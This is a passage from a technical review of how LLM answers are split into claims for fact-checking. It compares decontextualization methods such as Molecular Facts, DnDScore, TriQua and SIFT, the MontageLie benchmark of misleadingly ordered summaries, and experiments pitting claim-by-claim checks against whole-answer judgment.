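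Auditors also disagree about how finely to split claims, so the same list could pass one audit and fail another. Hu and colleagues consider it over-splitting to list a fighter jet's delays and budget constraints as two claims. Kartáč and colleagues apply nearly the opposite standard. They fault one list for keeping a drug's dose and frequency in one claim, and another for not stating in separate claims that a study was prospective, randomized and double-blinded.

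The claim list about dogs with sepsis shows how much an audit depends on what the auditor notices. Kartáč and colleagues included it among their 11 faulty lists because two of its claims were uninformative. One of them says that the evidence is the most current as of 2026. They didn't mention that the recommendation had been separated from its condition, which seems more likely to affect treatment. They may have accepted this because the condition appears in another claim. That would be reasonable if the verifier reads all the claims together, as theirs does, but not if it reads them one at a time, as RefChecker's does.

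The results of an audit may also depend on who does it. Researchers who check their own system know what its claims are supposed to mean, so they may overlook a missing word that would confuse someone else. A model with a strict list of criteria may reject claims that any reader would understand. A fair comparison would have the same people apply the same criteria to several kinds of text.

### From faulty claims to final scores

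An audit can find a faulty claim without showing whether the fault changes the result. A verifier may still recognize the intended meaning of a vague claim, or it may reject the answer because of a different claim. To test whether the faults changed their results, Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 faulty lists by hand and reran the rest of their pipeline.

Their score depends on how much harm each claim could do. A model rates the potential harm from 1 to 5, assuming that the claim is wrong and a vet acts on it. If claim *i* has a harm rating *w*ᵢ and a verdict *v*ᵢ of 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), the score is

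1 − Σ *w*ᵢᵖ(1 − *v*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢᵖ,

where *p* = 2.426. With this exponent, one claim rated 5 has about as much weight as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 combined. An unsupported drug dose therefore lowers the score far more than an unsupported detail about a study's sample size.

Correcting the lists changed the 11 scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. Extraction errors would therefore have little effect on a comparison of two systems, as long as both systems' answers were about equally hard to split.

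The effect varied across individual answers. Four scores didn't change, while three changed by more than 0.1. The largest change was from 1.000 to 0.733, which means a segment with a perfect score contained material that the verifier rejected once the list was corrected. That change would matter to someone checking the answer before treating an animal, even if the average change was small.

The simulation covers only the faults that the team noticed. It also uses the same verifier before and after the corrections, so it shows how much the scores changed but not whether the new scores were right. Even with a perfect list of claims, it can be hard to establish whether the scores are right. When veterinary experts judged whether the cited excerpts supported each claim, their agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

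The experts saw the extracted claims and the excerpts, but not the original sentences. If extraction had dropped a condition from a claim, the experts and the verifier both judged the claim without it, and they could agree completely about something the answer never said. The best model's verdicts correlated at 0.78 with the experts' judgments, but this figure doesn't measure extraction errors.

The same design affects the comparison with judging a whole segment at once. When four models gave each segment a single score without a claim list, their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.32 to 0.48. With the full pipeline, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.76. However, Kartáč and colleagues calculated the human scores from the experts' labels on the extracted claims, using the pipeline's own formula. This gives the pipeline an advantage it wouldn't have if the experts had judged the original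 segments.

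## Ways to keep context, and falsehoods no single claim contains

An extractor can keep conditions by including more of the answer in each claim. Each added detail makes the claim clearer, but the source must support that detail too.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate the conflict with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." It contains a figure and two conditions, the year and the exclusion. Suppose the source gives the same figure with the same exclusion, but for 2025. Or suppose the year and the exclusion match, but the source's figure is 65.5 million. With a strict verifier that accepts an undated figure, the scores would be:

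| How the extractor writes the sentence | Score if the year is wrong | Score if the figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "France has a population of 64.5 million" | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Three triplets, for the figure, its year and its exclusion | 2/3 | 0/3 |
| One claim with the figure and both conditions | 0/1 | 0/1 |

The short claim hides the wrong year. It can also cause a false alarm, because a source whose larger total includes the overseas departments would seem to contradict it. The full claim exposes the wrong year, but it scores zero, with no credit for the correct figure. RefChecker's triplets give partial credit when the year is wrong. However, the triplets for the year and the exclusion both begin with "France's population of 64.5 million", so a wrong population figure makes all three triplets fail.

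Longer claims also cause more false alarms, as longer answers do, because the verifier has to recognize the support for every detail.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose two criteria for how much context to add to a claim:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim means what it meant in the answer.
- **Minimality:** of all the rewrites that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the most documents would support.

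Among the rewrites with the right meaning, the best is the one that the most documents fully support.

In one example, an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson states that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a document about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but few documents mention them, so a verifier might reject the claim for reasons unrelated to the medal.

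Their procedure uses GPT-4-Turbo twice:

1. The model identifies the claim's subject and decides, from its own knowledge, whether other people or things share the name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year. If not, it returns "None".
2. The model rewrites the claim with a detail of that type, using the answer as context.

This procedure would probably leave the short claim about France unchanged, since few readers would confuse France with anything else. The criteria cover missing dates and conditions, but the procedure checks only whether the subject is ambiguous.

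Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often simpler rewriting prompts add too much. They ran two prompts, a plain one and a more restrictive one from the fact-checking system SAFE, on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They selected rewrites that implied at least two of the answer's facts, then had a model write an article supporting every fact in the answer except one that the rewrite had added. For instance, one prompt rewrote "The album was released in 2018" to also call the album a compilation. An article that doesn't call it a compilation supports the original claim but not the rewrite.

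The researchers then reviewed the rewrites that had lost support. They judged that 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the plain prompt's contained unnecessary details that changed the verdict. At these rates, an answer with 35 claims would have an average of 0.6 such rewrites with SAFE and 3.4 with the plain prompt.

A separate test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's document.

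| Claims | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, supported | Accuracy, unsupported | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Plain prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three methods helped, but even with Molecular Facts the verifier was wrong on 61% of unsupported claims. The plain prompt had the best overall accuracy. Molecular Facts had a clearer advantage in a hand check of 25 claims, where 13 of its rewrites were neither ambiguous nor overloaded, compared with 6 of SAFE's and 4 of the plain prompt's.

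Rewriting can also introduce details that aren't in the answer. If an answer names Charles Osgood without identifying him further, the rewriting model may add a profession from memory. The verifier then judges the answer partly on that added detail. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore's extractor sometimes adds information that isn't in the original text.

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, reduce this risk by making most repairs with fixed rules. If a name, date or number in the original sentence is missing from every claim, their program adds it to the claim closest in meaning. The program also replaces some pronouns, so "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes a claim about Albert Einstein. They prove that, with a perfect grammatical parser, repeated rule-based repairs eventually stop and never increase the number of claims that should be split further. A language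 model that repairs its own list can fix one such claim and create another, so they allow it only one attempt.

The rules are satisfied if a date appears in just one of the claims, though. The list "France has a population of 64.5 million" and "The figure is from 2026" would pass, even though a verifier given only the first claim wouldn't have the year. The rules also cover names and numbers but not words such as "excluding", so an extractor could drop the exclusion without triggering a repair.

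### Showing the verifier the claim and its context

Rewriting a claim to add context can make it unclear which part the verifier should judge. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a biography that wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The extractor lists three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false, but rewriting adds "1930s" to all three, so the score falls from 2/3 to 0/3.

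Rewriting sentences before splitting them causes the opposite problem. If every rewritten sentence introduces Tarantino as an American filmmaker, the extractor lists this true claim repeatedly, which raises the score.

DnDScore keeps both versions of each claim:

1. A model splits a sentence into small claims and writes a self-contained version of each, all in one call.
2. The verifier receives the source, the self-contained version as context, and the small claim.
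3. It decides whether the small claim is true, using the context only to interpret it.

DnDScore can keep the verifier from rejecting a correct claim because of an error in the added context. In one case, the self-contained version of a claim gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected that version, but with DnDScore it accepted the small claim that he began his wrestling career.

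Wanner and colleagues tested the method on biographies written by 12 models and on long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The table shows the average share of claims that the verifier accepted.

| What the verifier judged | Biographies | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small claim alone | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| Self-contained version alone | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| Small claim, with the self-contained version as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

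A higher share of accepted claims isn't necessarily more accurate. In the biographies, adding context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true but only 0.5% from true to false. Some of this change is surely an improvement, because many of the accepted claims had contained an unclear "he" or "she". Wanner and colleagues also report that a human check of a subset supported their findings.

The prompt may also make the verifier too lenient. As it appears in an earlier version of the paper, *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), it introduces the self-contained version of the claim with the words "Given the following context". That context comes from the answer under review and usually implies the small claim, so a verifier that treats it as evidence would be using the answer to confirm itself. The verifier in these tests, a small model based on the first Llama, may have been especially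 prone to this mistake. A safer prompt would label the context as an unverified statement, included only to explain names and references.

For the sentence about France, the verifier would check the short claim about 64.5 million and use the full sentence to interpret it. The year and the exclusion would still need their own claims. Otherwise, the verifier could accept the figure and treat a wrong year as background.

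### Attaching conditions as qualifiers

TriQua, published in August 2026, stores conditions separately from the main statement. Simple facts are triplets, as in RefChecker. A fact with conditions is a triplet plus *qualifiers*, each with a label and a value. In simplified form, the sentence about France becomes:

```
("France", "has population of", "64.5 million")
   time: "2026"
   excludes: "overseas departments"
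```

Qualifiers can also record a place, a cause, a position in a sequence or the origin of a statement. They would solve the earlier problem with the daily maximum, because "per day" could qualify ("Adults", "can take up to", "four tablets").

The verifier receives the triplet and all its qualifiers together. If it rejects the fact, it marks the words that are wrong. The score is the share of units without an error, where the triplet and its qualifiers each count as one unit and repeated units count only once. If the year is wrong, the sentence about France scores 2/3.

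But it also scores 2/3 if the figure is wrong and the verifier marks only "64.5 million" as unsupported. The year and the exclusion still count as supported units, even though the figure they qualify is wrong. This may be acceptable in an average over many facts, but a tool that flags errors should reject a whole fact when its main statement is wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. They tried five open models, each of which extracted and verified the facts. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, the results were:

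| Method | Pearson correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.085 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.090 |
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.082 |

TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models, but RefChecker ranked the biographies slightly better with three of the models. The gain from qualifiers is therefore small on this kind of text. Scoring each complete fact as one unit raised TriQua's average error from 0.082 to 0.092, which suggests that partial credit helps. But the human score was the share of supported atomic facts, which favored methods that count smaller units.

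The benefit is clearer in the extraction checks, where two models judged whether each extracted fact followed from the text and whether a reader could understand it on its own. The table gives the Qwen3.5 model's judgments on the biographies and on LongFact, which includes harder subjects such as virology and business.

| Method | Follows from text, biographies | Follows from text, LongFact | Stands alone, biographies | Stands alone, LongFact |
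|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.6% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 95.4% |

On LongFact, TriQua's facts were the most faithful to the text, while VeriScore's full sentences were easier to understand on their own. These checks don't measure missing facts. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts from LongFact and TriQua extracted 10,032, so RefChecker may have left out many.

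Qualifiers can also change the meaning if the extractor uses the wrong label or attaches a qualifier to another qualifier instead of the main statement. The two judges found harmful misuse at rates of 1.1% to 1.3% on the biographies and 1.6% to 2.2% on LongFact, but they agreed only moderately on which cases were faulty (a kappa of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues also warn that checking every component can make the verifier too strict.

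### Checking the evidence against the full claim

An extractor can also split a claim to collect evidence and then put it back together for a final check. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, do this with a method called SIFT, which they published in June 2026. It takes one claim and a set of documents:

1. A model decides which of six questions apply to the claim: who, what, when, where, why and how.
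2. For each applicable question, the model copies passages from each document that support or contradict that part of the claim.
3. The method combines these results into a first verdict.
4. The model looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the *full* claim. A supporting passage can change a rejection to an acceptance, and a contradicting one can do the reverse. The passage must actually appear in the documents.

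Dey and Collomosse measured accuracy and the *warranted* share, their term for the percentage of "supported" verdicts whose quoted evidence implies the full claim, according to an entailment classifier. A low share means the checker often accepts claims on evidence that doesn't establish them. The table gives the results for 1,000 short claims from the FEVER dataset.

| Model | Accuracy, claim not split | Accuracy, steps 1–3 | Accuracy, steps 1–4 | Warranted, not split | Warranted, steps 1–4 |
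|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 47.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

Splitting a short claim into six fixed categories lowered accuracy substantially. The study tested three models on four datasets, and in the ten combinations where accuracy fell, the final check (step 4) recovered 53% of the loss. The models were small, so the losses may be smaller with current leading models.

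The warranted share is a cautious estimate. When Dey and Collomosse compared it with human labels on two datasets, 98% of the verdicts counted as warranted were correct, but it included only 79% of the claims that truly had support.

Some false combinations can still pass. Suppose one document gives France's population as 64.5 million without a date, and another discusses a French election in 2026. The first seems to answer "what" and the second "when". If no passage contradicts the full claim, it stays accepted after step 4, even though no document gives that figure for 2026. The exclusion of overseas departments doesn't fit any of the six questions well, so it may go unchecked until step 4.

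To catch such combinations, Dey and Collomosse added a classifier that compares the full claim with every three-sentence stretch of the documents. This usually raised the warranted share, but neither the classifier nor a calibrated threshold can restore a name or an action that extraction missed.

The six categories lowered accuracy more than splitting itself did. When Dey and Collomosse used atomic claims instead, the largest loss of accuracy compared with not splitting fell from 27.6 percentage points to 7.4. They then had the verifier judge each atomic claim again with the full claim as context. Accuracy rose in 9 of 12 combinations, but the warranted share fell in 11, because the verifier accepted more claims, including some without adequate evidence. DnDScore's verdicts also moved mostly towards acceptance. A team that adds context should therefore check whether its verifier still rejects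 false claims.

### True events in a false order

All these repairs address errors inside individual claims. An answer can also mislead by how it arranges claims that are all true. Suppose a medical record reads, "The patient developed a rash on Monday and took the first tablet on Tuesday." A model summarizes this as "The patient took the first tablet and developed a rash." The record supports both claims, but most readers would conclude that the tablet caused the rash.

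If a true and a false account produce the same list of claims, any score based only on separate verdicts will be the same for both, however accurate the verifier is. This is true of an average, a minimum and a logical AND, because none of them depends on the order of the claims.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests for this weakness. It has 1,303 source texts from books and television scripts, each with a correct summary. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version rearranges these events so that Mike's violence seems to be a response to Amy going out with John.

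GPT-4o-mini helped create the false summaries:

1. It lists the events of the correct summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list.
3. The model writes a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happens after the previous ones.

A false summary is harder to notice when fewer pairs of events are in the wrong order. With *n* events there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the *shuffle degree* is the share of them that the new order reverses. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3 and the false summary uses 3, 1, 2, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the shuffle degree is 0.67. The "easy" false summaries have a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90, the "medium" ones 0.55 to 0.65, the "hard" ones 0.30 to 0.40 and the "extreme" ones 0.05 to 0.15.

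Two people, one of them a study author, reviewed 200 false summaries. At every level, they judged that at least 96% of the summaries changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

Zheng and colleagues measured each checker by AUC, the probability that it gives a correct summary a higher score than a false one. A checker that guesses gets 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Extreme | Average of all four levels |
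|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Whole summary | 61.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as the argument about separate verdicts predicts. AlignScore did slightly better, but it may not have detected the order. ROUGE, which only compares the words in two texts, scored about 54%, so the wording of the correct and false summaries must differ slightly. AlignScore's result also barely changed with the shuffle degree, whereas the larger models were better at detecting big rearrangements. Reading the whole summary therefore helped, but the larger models still missed many false accounts.

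### Scoring the order of events

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, checks the order separately:

1. A model divides the answer into *event facts*, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and *descriptive facts*, such as "Octopuses have three hearts".
2. It checks each fact against the source.
3. It arranges the supported events in two orders, one according to the source and one according to the answer.

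The order score is *O* = 1 − the shuffle degree between the two orders. If *E* and *D* are the shares of event facts and descriptive facts that the source supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events, then

DoveScore = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*.

Suppose an answer has eight event facts and two descriptive facts, all supported, but half the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while its FActScore would be 1.

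DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini's judgment of the whole summary. On the extreme level it scored 57.9%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini. This weakness comes partly from the formula, which gives every pair of events equal weight. An answer with 20 events has 190 pairs, so reversing the one pair that shifts the blame lowers the order score by only about 0.005. A checker that flags errors would do better to report each reversed pair so a person can decide whether it matters.

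The method also depends on a model putting the events in the right order. A summary that opens with the ending and then goes back in time can be accurate, but a model that treats the order of the sentences as the order of the events would penalize it.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and models in late 2026 would probably detect more false accounts when reading the whole text. Newer models wouldn't fix FActScore's method, because the claims would still leave out the order of events. *VisualMontage* (2026) applies a similar idea to images and tests newer models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Its 544 cases use sequences of authentic images to suggest something false. It compares the chosen order with a random one to isolate the effect of the arrangement. It tests whether models form false beliefs, which is a different task from checking an answer against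 its source.

### What better extraction can repair

Whether extraction preserves a meaning depends largely on whether the answer states it explicitly. If the summary of the medical record had said that the rash appeared *after* the first tablet, an extractor could list that as a claim, and the record would contradict it. *VeriFact* (2025) refines extraction partly to keep such relations between facts. When the answer only implies a relation, an extractor would have to guess what readers will infer, and it could invent a claim the writer never intended.

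| What the claims lose | Example | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the claim is about | "He received the Nobel Prize" | Rewrite the claim or show its context |
| A stated condition | "excluding overseas departments" | Keep it in the claim or attach a qualifier |
| A stated relation | "after", "because" | Extract the relation as a claim |
| An implied order | Events told in a misleading sequence | Compare the order of events, or check the whole answer |
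| An implied cause | The tablet and the rash | Check the whole answer |
| Balance | A benefit without its serious risk | Check the whole answer against the full source |

Because claim-by-claim scores ignore omissions, an unbalanced summary can pass. It could correctly report that a drug reduced headaches but omit that doctors stopped the trial because of liver damage. Dey and Collomosse call evidence an "undercutter" when it seems to support a claim but other context defeats it, and they note that SIFT doesn't solve this problem. A pipeline that extracts facts from the source could look for important ones missing from the answer, but it would need a good way to judge importance because most omissions in a summary are harmless.

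A general request to rate consistency, such as the one Zheng and colleagues gave their models, may not draw enough attention to these problems. It would be better to ask the model specifically whether the answer suggests an order or a cause that the source doesn't support, and whether it omits anything that would change a reader's decision. The pharmacist would still need the list of claims to find a wrong number in a long answer, since a model asked about the overall impression could easily miss "four tablets".

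## Experiments comparing claim-by-claim checking with judging the whole answer

MontageLie was built to expose a weakness of checking claims separately, so it can't show whether splitting an answer into claims helps with ordinary errors such as a wrong dose. Other experiments have tested this by checking the same texts with and without splitting. Ideally, only the splitting would change, with the verifier, source and human labels kept the same. Few experiments achieve this, because splitting often also changes the evidence the verifier sees.

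Text length also matters. In several of these experiments, the "whole" text is a single sentence of about 30 words. Splitting such a sentence into three claims is a different test from splitting a page-long answer into 50 claims.

### Two early experiments

An early result favored splitting answers into claims. *Ragas* (2023), which introduced the tool of the same name, tested it on WikiEval, a set of questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. According to *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered each question once with the source text and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer, agreeing 95% of the time. The claim-based score matched their choices more often than ChatGPT did, either when it rated each whole answer from 0 to 10 or when it picked the better of the two.

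All three methods were tested on the same answers and human choices, but their scores took different forms. Ratings from 0 to 10 can easily tie, and the experiment broke those ties at random. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) later showed the effect of ties by reporting a best case that counts them as correct, a worst case that counts them as wrong, and a middle case that gives half a point. An evaluator that chose correctly for 35 of 50 pairs, chose wrongly for 5 and tied on 10 would score 90% in the best case, 70% in the worst and 80% in the middle.

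WikiEval is also an easy test for a method that counts unsupported claims. An answer written without the source probably contains many of them, and the method only has to find more in that answer than in the other one. It could pass this test and still miss an unsupported claim such as "up to four tablets a day".

*MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from claim-by-claim checking in a test closer to everyday checking. The test combines ten datasets in which people labeled sentences, mostly written by models, as supported or unsupported by given documents. Eight checkers judged each sentence as a whole and then claim by claim, with typically two to four claims per sentence. When split, a sentence passed only if all its claims passed. The documents, checkers and labels stayed the same, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons. The table shows balanced accuracy.

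| Checker | Whole sentence | Split into claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7% | 73.2% | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6% | 72.7% | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Splitting multiplied the time and cost by two to four, so the paper advises against it until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. The paper makes an exception for document search, since searching with a single claim may find relevant documents that searching with a longer sentence would miss. Rewriting the sentences to stand alone didn't help either. GPT-4's accuracy stayed the same and MiniCheck-FT5's fell by 0.6 points.

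MiniCheck-FT5 may not need splitting because of how its developers trained it. For each fact in a sentence, GPT-4 wrote two statements that support the fact only in combination, then wrote a document containing all these statements. It also wrote versions with one statement missing. The checker had to learn to reject the sentence when any part of it lost its support, which is also the purpose of checking claims separately.

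### Weak and strong verifiers

Hu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, using two sets of short claims and two sets of chatbot answers. The claims were 382 sentences from Wikipedia (the WiCE dataset) and 400 political statements (ClaimDecomp). The answers were 184 from ChatGPT (FELM), averaging 67 tokens, and 396 from Bing Chat (BingChat), averaging 352 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini split each text using three different prompts, from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE. The verifiers were AlignScore, GPT-4o-mini and a larger MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. A text passed if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores was above 0.5. These are the balanced accuracies for three of the datasets:

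| Text | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 53.0% |
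| BingChat | MiniCheck | 52.2% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6% | 54.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |

On the short WiCE claims, two of the three prompts helped AlignScore, the weak verifier, and all three hurt MiniCheck, the strong one. The pattern was similar but weaker on the political statements, where AlignScore gained up to 5 points and MiniCheck lost up to 3. Even with the best prompt, AlignScore was only a few points better than guessing on WiCE, so replacing it would help far more than splitting its input.

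Splitting a text in this experiment also changed the evidence the verifier received, because each claim served as its own search query, in Wikipedia for WiCE and in Google for the other datasets. A pipeline that checks answers against a fixed leaflet doesn't have this complication, and its results could differ in either direction.

### Longer answers

Splitting has better F1 scores on longer answers, but these scores alone are weak evidence that it helps. Splitting with the VeriScore prompt raised MiniCheck's F1 on FELM from 48% to 68%. The published figures imply that F1 here measures how well a checker recognizes *supported* answers, which made up 99 of the 184, so a checker that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 70%.

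Splitting answers into claims mostly made MiniCheck accept more answers, whether or not they were supported. Without splitting, it accepted 38% of the supported answers and rejected 75% of the unsupported ones. When the answers were split with the VeriScore prompt, it accepted 77% and rejected 41%, so its balanced accuracy rose by only 2 points.

On BingChat, the FActScore prompt produced 58 claims per answer, and the two strongest verifiers' acceptance rates for supported answers changed in opposite directions. MiniCheck's rose from 23% to 87%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 84% to 17%. The scoring rule probably explains much of this. MiniCheck gives each claim its highest score across the ten search results, so a small claim has many chances to pass. GPT-4o-mini's scores come from the probability of its verdict, which is often close to 0 or 1, and the harmonic mean used to combine claim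 scores is very sensitive to values near 0. If 57 claims score 1 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.75 and the answer passes, but if that one claim scores 0.01, the mean is 0.37 and the answer fails.

When GPT-4o revised the FActScore claim lists for FELM using descriptions of common extraction errors, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting. The revision prompt also allowed GPT-4o to leave a text unsplit if it was already clear and concise.

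All the BingChat results lie between 50% and 57%, close to guessing, so they can't show whether splitting helps with long answers. The earlier HallDetect results can't show this either, because that comparison changed other things besides the splitting.

### When easier claims are worth the extra errors

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to verify than a long text, but extraction and repeated searching introduce errors. Let *A*(text) be the verifier's accuracy on whole texts and *A*(claim) its accuracy on simpler claims. Let *r* be the chance that a poor search result spoils the check of the whole text, *R* the accumulated chance of this across all the claims, and *D* the chance of an extraction error. Then

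accuracy without splitting = *A*(text) × (1 − *r*),

accuracy with splitting = *A*(claim) × (1 − *D*) × (1 − *R*).

Splitting helps when the second product is larger. For illustration, suppose that *r* is 5%, *D* is 8% and *R* is 10%:

| Verifier | *A*(text) | *A*(claim) | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

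The weak verifier gains a lot because claims are easier to judge, while the strong one has little room to improve and still loses accuracy to the errors that splitting adds. With these rates, a verifier that judges more than 87% of whole texts correctly would lose accuracy by splitting even if it judged every claim correctly. When the source is fixed, *r* and *R* drop out of the comparison, so splitting helps if *A*(claim) × (1 − *D*) is greater than *A*(text).

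The formula describes the trade-off but can't predict its outcome, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms. It also treats accuracy on a typical claim as accuracy on the recombined answer, although mistakes on single claims add up when there are many claims.

Three further tests varied the length of the text. In the first, the researchers added the preceding sentences to each WiCE claim. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now raised it slightly, to between 55.6% and 56.5%. This fits the account, but the longer texts kept the labels of the original claims, so a text labeled "supported" could contain an added sentence that had no support. Such wrong labels may explain part of the fall.

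The opposite test cut the FELM answers into short claims. There, splitting lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy from 62.9% to between 59.8% and 61.9%.

The last test controlled the number of claims. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts, each from one to nine BingChat sentences, and had GPT-4o split each text into an exact number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell as the number of claims grew. For longer texts, F1 tended to rise and then fall, and the best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences. Given this, a developer could reasonably start with one claim per sentence rather than with the smallest possible facts.

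### Recent models on short claims

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2026 with much stronger models. They used ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims, each paired with its evidence, so splitting couldn't change which evidence the verifier received. In each test, a single model judged the claims whole and also split and checked them using three methods, including the researchers' own TriQua, which attaches conditions to triplets. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones.

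| Model | Not split | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2% | 78.4% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 83.7% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 76.3% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Judging the whole claim scored highest with every model, although it beat TriQua by only 0.3 points with the largest Qwen model. The models reasoned at length before answering, so they may have checked claims part by part without being asked to. That would reduce the benefit of explicitly splitting the claims.

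Splitting mainly increased false alarms. With Qwen3.5-122B, TriQua caught 96.5% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 26.6% of supported ones, compared with 96.4% and 19.2% without splitting. With three of the other four models, TriQua caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than the check without splitting, so breaking a short claim into parts didn't reveal errors the models would otherwise have missed.

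Liu and colleagues then read 50 claims that the label and the whole-claim check called supported but TriQua rejected.

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The original claim or its label was flawed | 23 |
| TriQua was too strict or misjudged the evidence | 20 |
| TriQua split or represented the claim badly | 4 |
| The claim or the evidence contained a typo or inconsistency | 2 |
| The text was an instruction, not a factual claim | 1 |

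So in nearly half the cases, TriQua had found a real problem, such as an overstatement that the annotators had accepted. These flawed labels could greatly affect the comparison. The published rates imply that ClearFacts has about 900 supported claims and that TriQua wrongly rejected about 67 more of them than the whole-claim check did. If 46% of those 67 labels were flawed, correcting them would turn about 31 of TriQua's errors into correct verdicts and about 31 of the whole-claim check's correct verdicts into errors. The gap would shrink from about 67 claims to about 5.

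However, this calculation favors TriQua because the sample contains only disagreements in which the label matched the whole-claim check. Nobody examined claims that TriQua accepted and the other check rejected, where flawed labels would have the opposite effect. TriQua's developers also did the reading. The safest conclusion is that, on short claims, whole-claim checking is at least about as accurate as splitting, though its lead may be smaller than the table shows.

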